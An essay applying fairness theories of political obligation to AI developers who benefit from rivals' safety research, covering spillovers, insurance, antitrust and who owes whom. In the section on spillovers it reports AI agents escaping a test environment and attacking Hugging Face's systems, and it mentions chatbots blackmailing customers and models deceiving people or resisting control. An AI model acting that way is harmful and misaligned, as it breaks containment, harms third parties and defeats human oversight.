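Most readers will probably agree that the man must serve, but it is less clear that he must serve *because he benefits*. Suppose the enemy has promised to spare him, and he has good reason to believe it. He now gains nothing from the army, yet many people would still expect him to help prevent the massacre of his neighbours. Readers may therefore be responding partly to a duty to rescue people in danger, which doesn't depend on what the rescuer wants for himself. Klosko replies that the duty must be one of fairness because it depends on what the other inhabitants do. But a duty to join in a rescue might also depend on what others do, since nobody can save a whole territory alone.

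### Klosko's conditions

Klosko sets three conditions. The good must be worth the effort of providing it, we must be able to presume that recipients want it, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko judges whether a good is worth its burdens for the community as a whole, and so for its typical member. The benefits must *obviously* outweigh the burdens, since having to join is a burden in itself. The Greek historian Thucydides describes how the people of Melos, who prized their freedom above everything, faced an Athenian force they couldn't hope to beat. Klosko thinks a Melian who wanted to surrender had no duty to fight, because the defence was too likely to fail to be worth its burdens. "Hopeless causes require volunteers," he writes, and he says the same about the defenders of the Alamo in 1836, whose commander let anyone leave who wished to.

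A scheme can also benefit most people more than it burdens them, yet ruin a few. An army may have to sacrifice some soldiers to save the rest, and Klosko thinks those soldiers must go if the mission matters enough and the army chose them fairly. That is easier to defend if all the soldiers faced the same risk beforehand than if one could see from the start that he would lose. Klosko allows in a footnote that a person with very unusual beliefs may owe nothing if nobody can show that he benefits enough.

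The farmer's drain isn't a presumptive good, because her neighbour had managed with a wet field before. He could still hardly deny that a better crop is worth money, and a lawyer might call that benefit incontrovertible.

Roads are discretionary too on Klosko's definition, so his principle might seem to justify little more than Nozick's minimal state. He rejects the idea that enough discretionary goods add up to a presumptive one, because if it is wrong to make someone pay for one thing he could do without, it is worse to make him pay for ten. He argues instead that someone who already owes support to a scheme for a presumptive good must also help provide the scheme's discretionary goods, unless he can show that the whole package is no longer fair or no longer worth the burden it places on him.

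Suppose defence is worth £5,000 a year to a man and costs him £500. The government adds a park that is worth £10 to him and costs him £40. The package still leaves him £4,470 better off, so he must pay for the park. But the government could keep adding things he doesn't want until it had used up almost everything he gains from defence. Only the fairness condition could stop it, and Klosko requires the man to show that the whole scheme is unfair, which is much harder than showing that the park is a bad bargain for him.

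Bieber and de Jongh (2023), in *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*, quote Rawls's stricter view that there is no more reason to make people pay for unwanted benefits that others desire than to make them pay other people's private expenses. They also discuss *honest holdouts*, the philosopher David Schmidtz's term for people who sincerely oppose a public good because it does nothing for them or makes them worse off. Philosophers usually let holdouts object to discretionary goods but not to essential ones. Bieber and de Jongh doubt that anyone can sort goods this way. A city park looks discretionary, but during the COVID-19 lockdowns many people in crowded cities relied on parks to stay well. How much people need a park also depends on what else the government provides and on what kind of park it is. A holdout who has no use for picnics therefore can't refuse all payment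 for a park that also protects health, though he might still object to paying for its boating lake.

### Whose judgement counts

Klosko says a good is essential to a community if there are strong, reasonable grounds for believing that its members "regard (or should regard)" it as necessary for acceptable lives. The words in brackets matter because what a person says she wants may differ from what she would pay for if non-payers could be excluded, and both may differ from what it is reasonable for her to want.

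Suppose Ruth is a pacifist whose country charges every adult £500 a year for defence, and she says she doesn't want to be defended. If saying so were enough to excuse her from paying, anyone else could save £500 by saying the same, whether or not they meant it.

Now suppose the government could put the pacifist on a list of people the army would not defend. If she would rather go on the list than pay, she doesn't want defence at that price, though she may still very much want to be safe. Like Song's vegetarian, who would rather drink polluted water than have her neighbours butcher cattle to clean it, she objects to how other people provide the benefit. So the question is whether she would pay for safety *that depends on an army*. Someone who only pretended to be a pacifist would pay rather than go on the list.

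This test also puts a figure on how much the benefit is worth to the recipient. Someone who would pay at most £200 for defence isn't, by her own reckoning, getting £500 worth. But the figure depends partly on how much money she has. A poor woman might offer only £50 because she needs the rest for food, and it would be odd to conclude that she cares less about being invaded than a rich man who would offer £5,000.

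If the standard is what it is reasonable to want, whether Ruth owes her £500 depends on what we count as reasonable for her. If we consider only her physical safety, she gains a good deal from the army's protection against invasion, so it is reasonable for her to want it and she owes the money. But if what is reasonable for her depends on her deepest convictions, she can reasonably refuse, and she owes nothing. Applying the standard therefore requires someone to decide whether her pacifism is part of what is good for her or a mistake about it.

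Klosko seems to have changed his mind about conscientious objectors. In 1987 he said that an objector still had a duty to serve, though his objection might override it. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, he accepts that a sincere pacifist willing to face the consequences of having no army may have no duty of fairness to support one. The difference matters because a pacifist whose duty is overridden might still owe something else, such as two years' work in a hospital, while one who never had the duty would owe no substitute.

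Klosko borrows his standard from *United States v. Seeger* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court considered which beliefs qualify someone as a conscientious objector. The belief must play a role in the person's life like the one belief in God plays in an orthodox believer's. Officials have to judge only whether the person really holds the belief and whether it clearly conflicts with what the state requires, not whether it is well founded. Even if Ruth meets this standard, she might still owe her share for the courts, public health and clean air.

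A man who refuses because he wrongly thinks no country would ever invade is harder to excuse. He means what he says and wouldn't pay to stay off the list, but he would if he knew the facts. (A developer who denies the danger that others' safety research addresses may be in a similar position.) Ruth understands what the army does and rejects it anyway, so learning more facts wouldn't change her mind.

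### Refusals that cost nothing

Klosko thinks that people who reject a presumptive good must be sincere and have reasonable arguments. As a first check, he proposes an *alternative test*, in which they explain how they would cope if refusing the good really meant going without it. A man who says he doesn't need the American military because he owns a Glock pistol fails this test. Passing doesn't prove that a person is sincere, but Klosko takes failure as a strong sign of insincerity.

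People can also come to believe what suits them. In the fable, the fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Klosko suspects that many people who deny human-caused climate change have done something similar, since most of them have political or commercial reasons to wish it were false. He thinks a belief without reasonable support, even a sincere one, doesn't free them from a duty to help.

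The alternative test favours people who are good at arguing, and a sincere man who can't explain himself might fail it. Klosko imagines Debby, who looks for a philosophy that would excuse her from paying for defence and settles on libertarian anarchism. He admits that she might pass, because clever theorists have already worked out her answers. She still has the duty to pay, since she doesn't really believe what she is saying.

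Renzo argues that Klosko confuses whether someone has a duty with whether others may treat him as if he did. If everyone needs a good, a rational person would want it, but people don't always want what it would be rational to want, and some anarchists really don't want the state's protection. Renzo thinks these anarchists have no duty of fairness to pay for it. But he also thinks Simmons, who holds that people owe only for benefits they take willingly and knowingly, wrongly excuses some people who have talked themselves out of wanting a benefit.

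In Renzo's example, a deadly virus is spreading, and the government adds an antidote to the water of every household that pays a tax. Anna refuses to pay, expecting to go without, but the government secretly treats her water anyway. Like Beth, who refused the kidney, she owes nothing in fairness. In another version, Anna knows about the secret policy. She doesn't want to pay, but she doesn't want to think of herself as a cheat, so she dwells on how rarely she falls ill and on the people who say the virus isn't dangerous, until she believes she doesn't need the antidote. Renzo thinks this Anna does owe the tax, because her wish for a free ride produced the belief. If she had talked herself into the same belief out of terror of the virus, she would owe nothing.

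Renzo turns this into a *Counterfactual Condition*. A person has genuinely refused a benefit only if she would still refuse it in the situation most like the real one in which a desire to free-ride had not distorted her beliefs. For example, Carl thinks he doesn't need national defence because he likes to believe he can look after himself, while Philip thinks so because it saves him money. They are equally wrong, but only Philip owes a share, because his refusal depends on a desire to free-ride.

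Arneson would probably not excuse Carl, since Carl leaves his neighbours as much to do as Philip does. Real people also have mixed motives. A man who hates paying taxes may also like to think of himself as self-reliant, and he probably couldn't say which attitude came first.

Renzo concedes that people can hardly ever tell whether somebody meets his condition. He therefore adds a *Plausible Rejection Condition* for practical use. Anyone who rejects a presumptive good must give plausible reasons for thinking that he isn't deceiving himself or others. He needn't convince others that he would be safe without an army, but citing his black belt in karate isn't enough. The more important the good, and the harder it is to get without the state, the better his reasons must be. If he can't give good enough reasons, others may treat him *as if* he had a duty to contribute, even though he may not have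 one.

Renzo compares this to how railways treat passengers who say they have lost their tickets. Some of them did buy one, and it is wrong to make those people pay twice, but if the railway believed everybody, far more people would travel without paying. Similarly, he expects that excusing everyone who rejected defence would encourage liars and self-deceivers, until honest contributors began to drop out. He thinks this would be worse than charging a few sincere people who can't explain themselves.

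That is probably right about the consequences, but the passenger chose to board a train and could have looked after his ticket. Renzo's sincere objector made no such choice, so making him pay because others are dishonest is harder to justify.

### Who decides

Even people who want defence will disagree about what it is worth and what each should do in return. In *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, Klosko (2025) replies to Brown and the philosopher Jiafeng Zhu, who argue that people who owe something for a benefit may choose how to repay it. In Klosko's example, Alicia turns 18 and must serve two years in the army, but she would rather make documentaries about the army. She may sincerely think that this is an equal contribution, but people tend to overrate what they do and to judge moral questions in their own favour. The army's officials have the same weaknesses, so Klosko can't assume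 that they are right and she is wrong.

For many goods, Klosko would leave the decision to the recipient. His local public radio station, for example, asks listeners for $10 a month. Tastes vary so much that the station could hardly prove that each listener gets $10 worth of pleasure from it, and people could live without it if it closed. Klosko thinks defence is different because nearly everyone gains more from it than they give up for it, and because its collapse would be a catastrophe. Alicia might reply that the army already has enough recruits. But if it needs only half of those eligible, a fair lottery should decide who stays at home, rather than Alicia exempting herself.

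Klosko thinks people should vote on which goods are indispensable, how to provide them and who must contribute what. He defends voting because it gives everyone an equal say, and doesn't claim that majorities are usually right. Everyone therefore makes what he calls an "epistemic sacrifice" by setting aside their own opinion and deferring to the decision. But people needn't defer to decisions that are egregiously unfair or incompetent, and someone with strong enough reasons may show that the usual presumption doesn't apply to her.

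This is a good way for people who already share a scheme to decide how to run it, and a reasonable answer to Alicia, who admits that she owes something. It is a weaker answer to Ruth, who denies that she owes the scheme anything and so can also deny that she must defer to its votes. If nine-tenths of her fellow citizens vote that defence is indispensable, they have shown only that it is indispensable to them. Klosko can let her argue her case, but someone has to judge it, and she may reasonably want a judge who doesn't answer to the majority.

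### Paternalism

Wellman bases his charge of paternalism on each person's "right to choose whether and precisely how we would like to be benefited". Arneson replies that compulsion protects the contributors. He also points out that Wellman would enforce a duty to rescue a stranger even against someone who wrongly denied having it. A duty not to free-ride could be enforced in the same way.

The appeal to protecting contributors is convincing for Philip and anyone else who wants defence and hopes others will pay for it. It works less well for Ruth, because the contributors can complain that she is taking a free benefit only if she *is* benefiting, and she says she isn't. Arneson discusses someone like her, who would turn the good down if she could because she doesn't think it is worth its cost. If she is right about that, he agrees that nobody may force her to pay. If she is wrong, authorities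 who make her pay override her judgement about her own good, but he denies that this is paternalism, because they aren't doing it for her sake.

He is right about the word, but Wellman's complaint was partly about who decides what benefits a person, and Ruth still doesn't decide this for herself. Renzo thinks the justification is even worse than ordinary paternalism, because the others impose a benefit on her and then cite their own costs as the reason she must pay. The core idea in *Paternalism and the principle of fairness* (2013) is that free riding is wrong at least when it leaves other contributors worse off, but excusing a handful of pacifists would cost each other taxpayer only a fraction of a penny.

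Wellman would avoid the problem by basing the duty on benefits to other people. In his example, Beth has a heart attack, and Alice takes Carolyn's car without permission to get Beth to hospital. Nobody has to presume that Carolyn wants anything. He argues that, in the same way, a state may coerce its citizens because other people would be in grave danger without it. This would also explain why the man the enemy had promised to spare might have to serve.

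Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, objects that people normally have to rescue strangers only when doing so isn't a great burden, whereas citizens may have to pay heavy taxes or fight in a war. Wellman answers in a footnote that the burdens of citizenship are small after subtracting its benefits. Klosko points out that Wellman is then relying on benefits to the person he coerces, which is what Wellman criticized the fairness theory for doing. Wellman could say that these benefits only reduce the burden of the rescue and aren't the reason for it. But somebody would still have to decide how much to subtract for Ruth, who thinks the army's protection is worth nothing to her.

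### Duty, amount and burden of proof

Presuming that everybody wants a good doesn't determine how much each person owes. If defence is worth £5,000 a year to each person, everyone would gain under a flat charge of £500, but they would also all gain under a tax of £50 on the poor and £3,000 on the rich. It also doesn't determine how much defence to buy, since people may all need an army without needing the last ten aircraft it orders.

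Policies on COVID-19 differed in a similar way. Denmark largely closed down, while Sweden kept its schools, bars and restaurants open. According to Klosko, by January 2023 Sweden had suffered 22,645 deaths in a population of 10.4 million, and Denmark 8,013 in a population of 5.87 million. Nearly everyone in both countries presumably wanted protection from the disease, but we can't infer from this how many would have accepted more deaths to keep schools open. A Dane who preferred the Swedish policy didn't want what her government chose, so if she had a duty to obey the Danish rules, it must be because the decision was fair.

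The presumption doesn't create a duty either. On Renzo's view, a person owes a share only if she wants the benefit, or would want it if she were honest with herself. On Arneson's, her duty depends on whether the good really benefits her. On both views, the fact that nearly everybody wants defence is good evidence that a stranger meets the condition, but it doesn't itself make her owe anything.

The presumption is more useful for deciding who has to prove what. Klosko requires the members of a scheme to prove first that the good they provide is indispensable, worth its cost and fairly shared. Nozick's broadcasters couldn't do that, so they would have to leave the man alone. A government that can prove this about defence may reasonably send everyone a bill and wait for objections. But if Ruth pays her £500 and later convinces a court that she would always have preferred to go without an army,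 she has a good case for getting the money back, because the presumption that justified her bill was false.

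## How one AI developer's safety research benefits others, and who pays now

When an AI developer finds a way to make its models safer, its competitors often benefit without asking or paying for it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They define safe development as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accident or misuse. Any rival could read these papers for free.

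Safety research can also produce tools and tests that others use, prevent accidents that would discredit the whole industry, and lower the risk of a catastrophe. These benefits reach different people, and some are easier for a developer to keep to itself.

### Four kinds of spillover

A developer can exclude others from using a new training method by keeping it secret, but once published, the method is nonexcludable unless the developer has a patent. The main beneficiaries are companies with enough computing power and skilled staff to use the method, along with their customers. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not publish everything: a safety technique may also make models more capable, which would help competitors; describing a defence may help people get round it; and some companies may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

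Developers also release tests for dangerous behaviour and software for examining models. A company can restrict these more easily than ideas, by requiring a licence or running the tool on its own computers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its members access to a powerful unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to search critical infrastructure for security flaws, and only members had access, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of such arrangements. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use the term "club good" for a good that is excludable but nonrival. People who depend on the infrastructure also benefit when somebody repairs the flaws, even if they aren't members. Tests are not perfectly nonrival, however. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well without being any safer, so one careless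 developer can make a test less useful to everyone else.

A developer that prevents an accident also protects other developers from the backlash. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares AI with nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But a shared reputation can also discourage openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer and damning evidence began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for an out-of-court settlement.

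An AI accident in July 2026 also affected more than the company responsible. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), most of them running an internal OpenAI model, escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cited the incident when he called on the whole industry to slow down.

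Rivals receive this protection whether or not they want it, and no developer can withhold it from them. The companies with the most business to lose in a backlash gain the most. But if customers blame only the company that had the accident, its rivals may profit by winning those customers.

Safety research benefits the most people by lowering the risk of catastrophe, such as somebody using an AI system to spread a deadly virus. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that safe AI development may be a global public good, like a stable climate. It protects people who have never used AI as well as developers and their customers, and nobody can opt out. However, when a developer makes its own model safe, the danger from other models remains unless their developers use its methods or find their own.

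### How a method passed between developers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-documented example of a method that several developers have used. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as a score. Further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017.

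Anthropic built on this in its *Constitutional AI* paper of December 2022. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so Anthropic had an AI model judge which of two answers was less harmful, using a written list of principles. It still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness. By January 2025 OpenAI had published a paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the text of its safety rules before it answers. Trout cites both papers as examples of how companies have refined human feedback, and says such methods remain central to the most advanced models. This doesn't show that OpenAI took its idea from Anthropic. Anthropic's use of earlier work is clearer, because its paper openly adapts the existing method.

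The method could have reached Anthropic even if OpenAI had kept it secret instead of publishing it. Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper while he worked at OpenAI, and he would still have known the method when he left to co-found Anthropic.

Delaney and colleagues note that human feedback, which began as a safety technique, also makes AI systems more likely to respond helpfully. Anthropic therefore got a better product as well as a safer model from research that its competitors had partly paid for, and OpenAI and Google could sell better products too.

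In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the tests focused on models already available to the public. Both companies had agreed to the tests, so neither received an unrequested benefit from the other, but any other developer could learn from the published results.

### Why developers may spend too little

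A developer that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit, so the usual economic argument suggests it will do too little of it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI businesses, thinks several features of the industry make the shortage worse. Safety research mostly produces ideas and code, which spread more easily than equipment. Much of the cost also comes before there is anything to sell and doesn't depend on the number of customers. A developer with a tenth of the market may therefore pay as much for a piece of research as a monopolist would, but have only a tenth of the sales to recover that money.

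Competition encourages some safety work. A chatbot that makes up facts loses customers, so its developer has good reason to fix it. But customers can't easily tell whether a developer has reduced a small chance of disaster, and a start-up that needs new investment may worry more about falling behind its rivals. Trout cites as evidence of neglect reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

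The survey suggests that experts think there is too little safety research, but it doesn't show that spillovers are the reason. Overconfident founders would spend too little on it even if they received the whole benefit, and Trout thinks overconfidence is part of the problem.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out part of the argument mathematically. In its model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally how much to sell. If the AI gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the cost, not the provider.

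A firm's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. Tsoy sets *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the firm's own data, *n* is the provider's data (counting the original model as one unit), and ρ is between 0 and 1. The provider's data helps every firm but counts for less than a firm's own data because it is less relevant to that firm's business.

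Each firm adds data until *N* reaches the level most profitable for that firm. If the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls. The provider may still do too little for the industry as a whole, because it negotiates fees after paying for training. The firms don't have to reimburse that cost, so they negotiate only over how to divide the gain from using the model.

Suppose extra training would cost the provider £600 and be worth £100 to each of ten firms. If the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power and the firms pay by subscription, the provider can charge each firm £50 more. That would bring in only £500, so the provider wouldn't do the training, even though it would be worth £1,000 to the firms together. The provider and all ten firms would be better off if each firm paid an extra £65, but each firm negotiates separately and has no reason to pay more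 for something that mostly helps the others. If the firms pay according to how much they use the model, the provider collects even less.

Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because competition among the firms has the opposite effect. If part of each firm's £100 comes from customers it would otherwise lose to the other nine, the training is worth less than £1,000 to the industry. For a similar reason, the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

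The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the people who benefit without paying in full are a provider's customers, not its rivals. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that adding other providers would reduce the fees without changing how much the providers invest, as long as firms can't easily switch between them. Even then, one provider's research doesn't improve another's model, so the result doesn't directly show how much safety research rival developers will do. But a developer that can't collect the full value of its safety work from paying customers is even less likely to collect it from competitors.

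### Why they might share it anyway

A developer that spends too little on safety may still be willing to share what it learns. One argument is that sharing safety research protects a developer's own business, while sharing capabilities research gives up an advantage. If one company's chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, a rival can show that its own chatbot can. But if the chatbot tries to blackmail the customer, the rival will find it hard to prove that its own never would, since such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. A disaster that kills customers would also shrink the rival's market.

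One objection is that safety research largely improves a model's judgement about which requests to refuse. Customers can easily see when one model refuses a harmless request that another answers, so a developer has as much reason to keep this work secret as any other improvement. The objection is less convincing for research on whether models deceive people or resist control. Customers can't judge either by trying two chatbots, and developers now study them much more than when refusals were the main concern.

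Delaney and colleagues describe other incentives to do safety work. A good reputation helps a company attract staff and customers, and some research helps it comply with regulations. Research that makes a product more useful may pay for itself. That incentive makes a company more willing to do the research but less willing to publish it. Blomquist and colleagues see the same conflict for governments, since sharing a safety advance with another country may also mean sharing a more capable technology.

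### Who pays now

Developers pay for much of the safety research on their own models, but they seldom say how much they spend. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. That figure includes computing, salaries and data for all its research, not just safety. Even OpenAI might struggle to separate its safety spending from the rest, because work like human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful.

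Developers have pooled very little money by comparison. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and announced a fund of just over $10 million for outside safety researchers, with some of the money coming from philanthropists.

Governments pay for safety research and testing, and philanthropists also fund research. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant programme whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, an institute at the US Commerce Department has completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models, many of them before release. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic grant-maker, said in early 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months.

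The funders announced these sums at the start, and later grants may have added to them. Together, the announced sums come to less than 2% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024.

Outside money can make the most difference where developers have little reason to pay. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues identified three such areas: building small models that deliberately misbehave so that researchers can study them, preventing harm when AI systems interact, and designing systems that are safe from the start. Only three of the 80 papers from the three companies were on these subjects.

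### Insurance and shared liability

Trout proposes making an insurer pay for research that no single developer would fund. Suppose a project costs £10 million and would cut expected losses by £3 million at each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone. But an insurer that covered all five would expect to save £15 million in claims, so the project would be worth its cost.

Trout wants the law to require a few leading developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. They couldn't use insurers they owned individually, because those would have no reason to pay for research that helped competitors. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover, so the developers could form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably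 charge more. Either arrangement would force the companies involved into a joint venture on safety research.

Insurers in some other industries already support safety work. American car insurers fund an institute that tests vehicles and develops safer designs, and the nuclear industry's mutual insures only companies that belong to the inspection institute. But the operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance when the accident happened, although from an insurer they didn't own. Trout accepts that insurers won't fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they cover. And where courts judge a company's carelessness by the industry's usual practice, an insurer that covers every developer may not want to raise that standard, because customers who fell short of it would be easier to sue.

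Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes shared residual liability. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. American regulators use a similar formula to charge banks for deposit insurance.

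Suppose a catastrophe causes £50 billion of damage and the developer responsible can pay only £20 billion. A rival liable for a third of the remainder would owe £10 billion. If that rival has a safety tool that would reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point, it can expect to save £100 million by giving the tool away. Friedman argues that developers would therefore want to share tools and monitor one another.

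This would give developers a reason to share even if they didn't care about their common reputation. The formula is a weakness, though, because if a developer's share depends mainly on its size, a large and careful company will owe more than a small and reckless one. The threat of a bill would also do little to motivate developers if the catastrophe would destroy the companies that are supposed to pay or the courts that would make them.

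The government could instead subsidise the research. In Tsoy's model, subsidising the provider can correct its underinvestment, and taxes on the provider and the firms can cover part of the cost. A minimum safety standard costs the government less, but if it is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

### What competition law allows

Any agreement among developers to share costs must comply with competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, outright, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act calls for the same weighing for qualifying joint research, and it can reduce the damages if the venture turns out to be illegal. Rivals could therefore probably pay jointly for a common set of safety tests, as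 long as they didn't also exchange prices or product plans.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier. If several developers promise not to train a more powerful model until they know how to control it, a court could treat the promise as a restriction on output, which the joint research statute doesn't protect. Felstead wants Congress to amend the statute to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

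The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei published his call to slow down. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, and that critics feared it would strengthen the largest companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't think they needed a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about dangers such as biological threats and loss of control over AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill.

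Officials were doubtful. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect existing companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In 2014 the two agencies said much the same about companies sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement is a useful model for sharing safety research, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release products.

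In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to a panel of competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against a loss of competition, because a Supreme Court decision arguably prevents it. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts, but their answers are close to what Kanter and Ferguson said in public.

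Companies have had little official guidance on cooperating with competitors since the agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on new ones. Felstead worries that developers will avoid even lawful cooperation because an investigation would be so costly. Trout thinks compulsory insurance would help, since a government-approved mutual insurer could set safety practices without exposing its members to a competition case. Developers that cooperate without such approval already face some risk. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology.

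## What developers who benefit from others' safety research owe

Suppose developer A spends £12m on a method that makes AI models less likely to help people build weapons. The method replaces older safeguards and saves A £15m. A publishes it for anyone to use. B adopts it and saves £10m, and C, a smaller company, adopts it and saves £3m. D ignores the method but gains £2m, because fewer accidents at the other companies make customers trust the whole industry more.

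The four developers' gains total £30m. If they split the £12m cost in proportion to their gains, A would pay £6m, B £4m, C £1.2m and D £0.8m, and each would still gain more than it paid. But nobody agreed to split the cost, and A is £3m better off even if the others pay nothing.

Nozick, Simmons and the others developed their views through cases about wells, valleys and armies rather than AI companies, so the conclusions below are inferences from their principles.

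| View | Who owes A? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Nobody | Nobody agreed to pay. |
| Simmons | Nobody | B and C accepted the method, but no cooperative scheme produced it. D has accepted nothing. |
| Arneson | Nobody | A worked alone, and gave away a method it could have sold. |
| Klosko | Nobody | A offered the method free, and D could do without its £2m. |
| Cullity | Nobody | No practice required users to pay, and A was working for its own benefit. |
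| Brown | Perhaps B and C, in kind | They let A work for their good, though A worked mainly for itself. |
| Restitution law | Nobody | A provided the benefit without a contract and lost nothing by doing so. |
| Porat's wider duty | Nobody | A could have made agreements first, and would have done the work anyway. |
| Economics | Nobody | Payment would not have changed what A did. |

A's profit matters less to this result than one might expect. Suppose the research had cost £18m, so that A lost £3m by doing it. An economist would want the others to cover the loss, perhaps with £2m from B, £0.6m from C and £0.4m from D. Their proportional shares of the whole cost would be three times as large. But if A went ahead without asking them, most of the philosophers would still say the others owe nothing, because A would have worked alone and given the method away.

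### The free method

A could have charged for a licence or kept the method secret from its competitors. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might also delay publication until the public cares more about safety, when publishing would do more for its reputation. A gave up a real advantage by publishing. By Arneson's argument about negotiation, the method was therefore a gift to B and C. They differ from Jones, who took water from a well whose owners expected users to help pay for it.

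A might answer that it had a good reason not to charge. If it had set a single licence fee of £4m, B would have paid, but C would not, because the method saves C only £3m. C's models would have stayed as dangerous as before, and the public would have borne the risk. On Olsaretti's view of socialised goods, people who include others in a benefit for a good reason may still ask them for a share of the cost, so perhaps B owes its £4m after all.

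The difficulty is that A never asked B to pay. It could have published the method with a notice that large companies using it should contribute, or charged B and let C have it free, but it set no such terms for B to break. If A had posted such a notice, B would look much more like a passenger who rides an honour-system train without paying, and even Arneson might say B should pay. He could say that B benefits from the low cost of a system without licences and inspectors, just as train passengers benefit from low fares.

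B and C may still owe A some gratitude. A did the research for itself, but publishing it was a separate act, which might have cost £1m in staff time and lost advantage. If A published mainly to make other companies' models safer, it comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions for gratitude, though its sacrifice would be the £1m, not the £12m. If A published to attract staff or please regulators, even its claim to gratitude is weak.

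### The safer industry

If the industry becomes safer, neither A nor D can stop D from being part of it. A would also find it harder to make an agreement with D than with B. Licensing a method to a competitor is ordinary business, whereas an agreement about how safe the industry should be, or how fast it should move, might break competition law.

Failing to negotiate with D doesn't by itself make A's work a gift. But this only removes an objection to charging D. Because A worked alone, there is still no cooperative scheme for D to exploit.

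Someone who cares most about whether A could have excluded the recipient, and so asked for payment first, will therefore worry more about D, even though B gained five times as much and chose to use the method. B's position is harder to defend if what matters most is whether the recipient chose to accept the benefit.

### A developer that denies the danger

D might say that AI poses no serious danger, so nobody did it a favour by reducing one. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance AI* reports a similar view from Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who sees no chance of the world ending by 2030. But he also said his company's success is "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services". A company that denies AI might kill everyone can still want customers to trust it.

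Suppose D agrees that £1.5m of its gain comes from customers' trust, but rejects the other £0.5m, which is supposed to come from a lower risk of catastrophe. Leaving out the disputed amount cuts D's proportional share from £0.8m to about £0.6m, so its denial would reduce any debt by a quarter. The reduction would be much larger if most of the gain were supposed to come from the lower risk of catastrophe.

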